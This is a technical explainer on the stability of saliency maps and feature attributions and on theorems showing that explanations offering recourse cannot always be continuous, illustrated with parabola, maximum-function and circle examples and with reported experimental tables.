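Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify images altered to cause mistakes. This tends to make its predictions less sensitive to small changes in the image. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with a block that smooths feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer passes to the next one. The block applies a Gaussian blur to each map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the originals.

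They motivate this with a bound for a single unit, H(w·x):

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ (largest |H″|)·‖w‖²·‖x′ − x‖

The bound requires a smooth activation function H. For a standard ReLU network, the largest second derivative is infinite, so the bound provides no guarantee. Blurring the feature maps doesn't remove the kinks in the units, so whether it helps has to be tested experimentally.

Bhusal and colleagues tested it on three datasets, using 1,000 images from each that all versions of the network classified correctly. Their measure of output stability compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores, and lower values are better. These are the results for plain gradient maps:

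| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Output stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blur | 80.3% | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blur | 80.8% | 2.54 | 0.24 |
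| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial with blur | 66.6% | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The faithfulness score is higher when removing the highest-scoring pixels makes accuracy fall quickly. The blur did not reduce this score for gradient maps, but the score for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.31 to 0.28.

Adversarial training made the maps more similar before and after adding noise to the image, and the Gaussian blur made them more similar still. But adversarial training worsened output stability on all three datasets, and the blur recovered only part of the loss. This may be partly because the measure divides by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes that change smaller, which can raise the result even if the map has become steadier.

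Accuracy falls far more than in the CIFAR-10 study of weight decay and softplus. Adversarial training causes most of the drop, but it also improves resistance to adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on such images rose from 4.8% to 54.3%.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from the ordinary network, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with added blur. In a direct comparison, 58% found the maps from the network with added blur the easiest to understand. Clean, stable maps can thus make a classifier look more reliable than it is, since the participants placed more trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

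### Networks with GELU or SiLU

Many current image models have no ReLU units to replace. They usually use GELU, which is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, or SiLU, which is z/(1 + e^(−z)). Both functions are smooth, and their second derivatives at zero are about 0.8 and 0.5, so they bend as sharply there as softplus with β = 3.2 and β = 2, respectively. A network that combines them with other smooth operations has a continuous gradient, and because pixel values are bounded, that gradient also has a finite Lipschitz constant.

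Myana and colleagues need such a constant for the theory of their method, entropy-regularised integrated gradients. At each step along the line from the baseline to the image, the method divides the change in the output among the pixels, using weights proportional to exp(g²/τ), where g is the pixel's partial derivative. The weights are nearly equal when τ is large, but when τ is small, almost all of the change goes to the pixels whose derivatives are largest in magnitude. Myana and colleagues prove that the instability caused by the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.

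ReLU networks have no such constant, so Myana and colleagues apply the theorem to a blurred version of the network, whose gradient SmoothGrad estimates. Because the constant grows without limit as the blur shrinks, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the ReLU network itself.

The maximum of two numbers shows why. With the baseline (0, 0) and τ = 3, which the paper recommends, the scores are (0.59, 0.42) at A and (0.42, 0.59) at B. Moving A and B closer to the tie changes only the scale of these scores, and only slightly. The jump at the tie therefore remains, though it is about a sixth as large as with ordinary integrated gradients.

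These scores are mostly a large equal share for each number, with a small difference between them. Max-sensitivity and relative input stability measure changes in the whole map, so they can be very low even if that difference reverses. Displaying the scores on a scale stretched from black to white would make the reversal fully visible.

Relative input stability adds to the earlier comparison of smooth and ReLU networks. These are Myana and colleagues' results for ordinary integrated gradients, where lower values mean more stable maps:

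| Network | Activation | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 0.69 | 30 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU in some stages | 0.90 | 23 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 0.35 | 19 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 0.47 | 21 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 0.64 | 42 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 0.66 | 134 |

The four smooth networks had the lowest max-sensitivities, but DeiT3 and EVA-02 were less stable than both ReLU networks by the relative measure. The new method was about 1,600 to 16,000 times as stable as integrated gradients by max-sensitivity, and the improvement was at least as large for the ReLU networks as for the smooth ones.

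A fairer test changes only the activation function. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* trained the same vision transformer on Imagenette once with ReLU and once with GELU. The average frequency of the gradient maps was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, so the network with kinks had slightly less grainy maps. The paper's theory predicts the opposite, and its experiments on convolutional networks found the opposite. The paper suggests that transformers may not meet the theory's assumptions, and concludes that the architecture affects how grainy the maps are more than the choice between ReLU and GELU does.

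## Advice on how to change a decision: when a jump is required

Smooth units make a network's gradient continuous, but continuity can be the wrong requirement when an explanation is used for recourse, even if the model has no kinks. Recourse, a common use of explanations, is advice on how to change an input to get a better decision. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what to do before applying again. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove that for some models no attribution can provide both recourse and continuity, even though two applicants with nearly the same records would expect nearly the same advice.

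### Recourse sensitivity

In their definition, someone with the input x can move to another input y only within a distance δ, because an income, for instance, cannot double overnight. There may be other limits, such as features that nobody can change or a cap on how many can change at once. The move is useful if its benefit is at least τ. The benefit can be the gain f(y) − f(x), or the new score f(y) if a high enough score means acceptance.

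An attribution R is recourse sensitive if, wherever a useful move exists,

R(x) = α·(y − x)

for some positive number α and some useful y. The scores, read as an arrow, must therefore point towards at least one useful move. The length of the arrow does not matter, and if no useful move exists, the scores can be anything.

The definition is lenient so that the theorem also covers stricter ideas of recourse. On its own, it is easy to satisfy with a counterfactual explanation, which is the change from x to the nearest input that brings enough benefit.

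The theorem concerns benefits that depend only on the outputs f(x) and f(y). It excludes trivial cases, such as a benefit that nobody can obtain, and requires an input space large enough for moves longer than δ. For every such benefit and every δ above zero, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The theorem does not show this for every model.

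### A parabola without continuous advice

Take f(x) = x², with moves of at most 1 and a required gain of 1. A move of length s changes the output by

s² + 2xs to the right

s² − 2xs to the left

If x is above 0, a full step to the right gains 1 + 2x, which is more than the required 1. A step to the left gains s·(s − 2x), which is less than 1 for every s up to 1, so only a move to the right is useful and R(x) must be positive. Likewise, R(x) must be negative if x is below 0, because only a move to the left is useful there. A continuous R would therefore have to be zero at x = 0. But a full step in either direction from 0 gains exactly 1, so R(0) must not be zero, and therefore no continuous rule works.

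This function's gradient, 2x, is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 2. At x = 0, however, the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show the person which way to move, even though they have two good options.

The conflict remains if we allow longer moves. With δ = 2, both directions work for any x between −0.75 and 0.75, so we can choose where the rule switches direction, but it still has to switch somewhere. With shorter moves, such as δ = 0.5, the conflict disappears because nobody strictly between −0.75 and 0.75 can gain 1. The advice can then pass through zero in that range, and the gradient is a valid rule.

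The failure extends beyond a single point. At x = 0.001, the gradient is only 0.002, so someone who reads the size of a score as importance would conclude that x hardly matters, although a step to the right gains 1.002. The gradient also points in opposite directions at −0.001 and 0.001, so two nearly identical people get opposite advice even though the rule is continuous. Continuity only means that the scores are small where the direction reverses.

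For the general proof, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven use a trough-shaped function, which a small ReLU network can compute. If people can move at most δ = 1, the output could be 0 for |x| up to 0.75, rise to 1 at |x| = 0.875 and stay there. Someone at −0.5 who needs an output of 1 can reach it only by moving left, and someone at 0.5 only by moving right. Everyone in between can reach at least one side, so the advice must never be zero. The gradient is zero everywhere inside the trough, so it is stable but gives no advice.

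### Raising the maximum of two numbers

The same reasoning applies to max(x₁, x₂). Suppose x₁ exceeds x₂ by g. A move that changes x₁ by v₁ and x₂ by v₂ raises the maximum by at least τ if v₁ ≥ τ or v₂ ≥ τ + g. The length of the move, √(v₁² + v₂²), can be at most δ.

If δ is at least √2·τ, the constant advice (1, 1) always works. A move of length δ in that direction raises both numbers by δ/√2, which is at least τ, so it does not matter which one is larger.

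If δ/√2 < τ ≤ δ, this advice no longer suffices. With δ = 1 and τ = 0.8, the useful directions at a tie are those within about 37 degrees of (1, 0) or (0, 1). These form two separate arcs, and the direction (1, 1) lies in the gap between them because it raises each number by only 0.71. Once x₁ leads by more than 0.2, only the arc around (1, 0) remains, and once x₂ leads by more than 0.2, only the arc around (0, 1) remains. A continuous rule would have to cross the gap or pass through zero to get from one arc to the other. Neither is allowed, so every valid rule must jump somewhere between these two leads.

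| Required gain τ, with δ = 1 | Useful directions at a tie | Is a continuous rule possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | One connected arc | Yes, for example (1, 1) everywhere |
| 0.8 | Two separate arcs | No |
| 1 | Only (1, 0) and (0, 1) | No |
| 1.1 | None | Yes, because no advice can help |

At τ = δ, each arc shrinks to a single direction, so away from ties the gradient's direction is the only right answer. The jump must occur exactly at the tie. This rule would get the worst possible score on a stability measure. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) raises a related concern, that the usual robustness measures may unfairly penalise changes in an attribution.

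The continuous explanations of the maximum fail this test near the tie. At A = (1.01, 1.00), a move of length 1 along the SmoothGrad scores for σ = 0.1, (0.53, 0.47), raises the output by 0.75. A move of the same length along the relevance-propagation scores, (0.51, 0.50), raises it by 0.71. Neither is enough for someone who needs an increase of 0.8, while following the gradient, (1, 0), for the same length would raise the output by 1.

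A jump is needed more often if the person can change only one of the two numbers, because the advice (1, 1) is not available. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven give an exact criterion for changes to a single feature. Leaving aside people who are already satisfied, a valid rule can avoid jumps exactly when everyone who has a useful move can be sorted into groups, one for each feature and direction, so that each group's advice works for all its members and no two groups touch. For the maximum with τ ≤ δ, everyone has to be in the group for raising x₁ or the group for raising x₂, and neither group can contain everyone. The two groups together fill the plane, so they must touch, and every valid rule jumps.

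### Where existing methods fail

On the parabola, SmoothGrad gives 2x for any amount of noise because the noise averages out, so it fails at 0 just as the gradient does.

For integrated gradients, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven consider a person who wants to lower the output of f(x) = e^(−x²), which peaks at 0, by some factor. Suppose the factor is 2 and the person can change x by at most 1. With a baseline of 0, the score is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0, so the advice is always to move left. At x = 2, however, a full step left makes the output about 20 times larger, while a full step right makes it about 150 times smaller. The advice is wrong for everyone with x above 1.

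Much of this failure comes from treating the score as the direction in which to change the input. The score at x = 2 is −0.98, which is correct as the difference in output from the baseline. Dividing it by the distance from the baseline gives an average slope of −0.49, so someone who wants a lower output would correctly move right, against the slope. Read this way, the method fails only at 0. The paper also treats integrated gradients as continuous for every model. They are continuous for the hump, but not for the maximum with the baseline (0, 0).

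A more practical example comes from van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. A program accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. It squares the difference between their average brightnesses, so the function is again the parabola, with that difference as x.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven made saliency maps for two rejected portraits, both of which would pass with a sufficiently darker background. For the first, the gradient and LIME with automatically chosen segments pointed towards more contrast. SHAP and LIME with hand-chosen segments for the person and the background did not. For the second, every map was flat. The gradient was zero at every pixel, so the person and the background had the same average brightness. LIME with hand-chosen segments gave all pixels the same large positive score, and SHAP gave them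 all the same tiny negative one. Changing every pixel by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these maps helped. These two examples don't show how often the problem occurs.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can also fail for a reason unrelated to continuity. When a function has a single feature and the baseline is 0, completeness forces that feature's score to be f(x) − f(0). For example, one function is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. Both get a score of 1 at x = 1, but raising x from there increases the first function's output and decreases the second's.

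The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues extends this to any class of models rich enough to contain such functions, including ReLU networks of moderate size. In the worst case, using these scores to decide whether to raise or lower a feature is no better than guessing. The scores might still be more useful on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ReLU networks on tabular data and convolutional networks on images, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the changes of interest and running the model on them instead.

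*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. This concerns a different kind of stability, because the ranking changes when one model is replaced with another while the input stays the same.

### Ways round the theorem

One option is to accept the jumps because they occur at few points. When the goal is to reach a preferred class, almost every x has a unique nearest suitable input, and counterfactual explanations jump only where several are equally near. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven object that every jump also affects the people near it, and that in extreme cases everyone is near one. The gradient of the striped function also has jumps near every input.

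Another option is to restrict the model. Nearest-point advice is continuous if the set of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but most neural networks do not.

Whether the condition holds depends on which decision the person wants. Suppose a classifier separates the inside of a circle of radius 1 from the outside. For people outside who want to get in, the target is convex and the advice is continuous. The target is not convex for people inside who want to get out, and the advice jumps at the center, since someone at (0.01, 0) should go to (1, 0) while someone at (−0.01, 0) should go to (−1, 0). If the longest allowed move, δ, is at least 2, everyone inside can leave in the same direction, so constant advice works, as it does for the maximum when δ is large. If δ is at least 1 but less than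 2, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove that no continuous rule exists.

The maximum has the same asymmetry. Suppose it is a risk score made from two laboratory readings, and a patient wants to lower it to 0.90. Both readings must then be at most 0.90, so the target set is convex. The shortest move that reaches this target is (−0.11, −0.10) at A and (−0.10, −0.11) at B = (1.00, 1.01), so the advice barely changes. Following the gradient at A would lower only x₁, and the score could then never fall below 1.00. The gradient's jump between A and B is unnecessary for lowering the score, but a jump is unavoidable in advice on raising it by nearly δ.

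Advice can also refer to more abstract features. The person at the centre of the circle can be told to increase their distance from the centre, and the person with the rejected portrait to increase the contrast. This advice is the same on both sides of the jump because the person chooses the direction.

Finally, an explanation can list several options. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven suggest giving a set of attributions, much as a convex function has a set of subgradients at a tie. For the maximum with δ = 1 and τ = 0.8, the sets of useful directions at A and B both contain an arc around (1, 0) and an arc around (0, 1), and the edges of these arcs differ by only about one degree between A and B. The set still changes abruptly when one number's lead passes 0.2, because the last direction in the other arc disappears, but people on both sides of that point share the better option. With τ = δ,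 the set at A contains only (1, 0) and the set at B only (0, 1), so listing all the options does not help.

Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, turn this idea into a method with a guarantee. Their set contains every counterfactual that is at most ε farther from the person than the nearest one. If the person moves by a distance s, their old nearest counterfactual gets at most s farther away, and the shortest possible distance shrinks by at most s. The old counterfactual therefore stays in the set if s is less than ε/2. Counterfactuals at the ε limit can still drop out after an arbitrarily small move.

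Such a set can be infinite, so Leofante and Potyka also propose an algorithm that returns at most five options. It starts from the nearest training examples with the desired decision, discards those that lie in similar directions, and moves the rest towards the person's input until they almost reach the decision boundary. They compared it with DiCE, a standard method for generating varied counterfactuals, on networks with two small hidden layers. They generated options before and after a small random change to the input, then measured the largest distance between an option in one set and its counterpart in the other. On the three datasets in their main results, this distance was 37% to 45% smaller than with DiCE, though results varied widely between inputs. The guarantee for the full set does not apply to this smaller set.

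### Whether recourse should come first

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven argue that when recourse and continuity conflict, recourse should take priority, because it is the purpose of the advice. Small differences can also be what someone wants to learn about. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) gives the example of research on climate change and sea turtles, where explanations should respond to slight changes in temperature. Its own method assumes that small changes are mostly irrelevant and aims for stable advice.

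Many people cannot change the decision with any move available to them. Recourse sensitivity then allows any scores, but a rejected applicant may take those scores as advice. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) measured how often this happens. In a dataset of 5,842 people, between 22% and 53% of those rejected could not change the decision, depending on the model. Another 25% to 41% could change it by altering one feature, and the rest had to alter at least two. In a larger dataset of 120,268 people, the share without recourse was between 0.2% and 16%. The useful explanation for people without recourse is that the decision is fixed, which an arrow showing a direction of change cannot convey.

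Even valid advice may have bad effects when many people receive it. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, found that offering recourse can be harmful at the system level and concluded that it is not reliably beneficial. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, identified one way advice can undermine itself. If many applicants follow it, the data change, and a model refitted to the new data may have a different decision boundary. Applicants who followed the advice exactly could then be rejected again.
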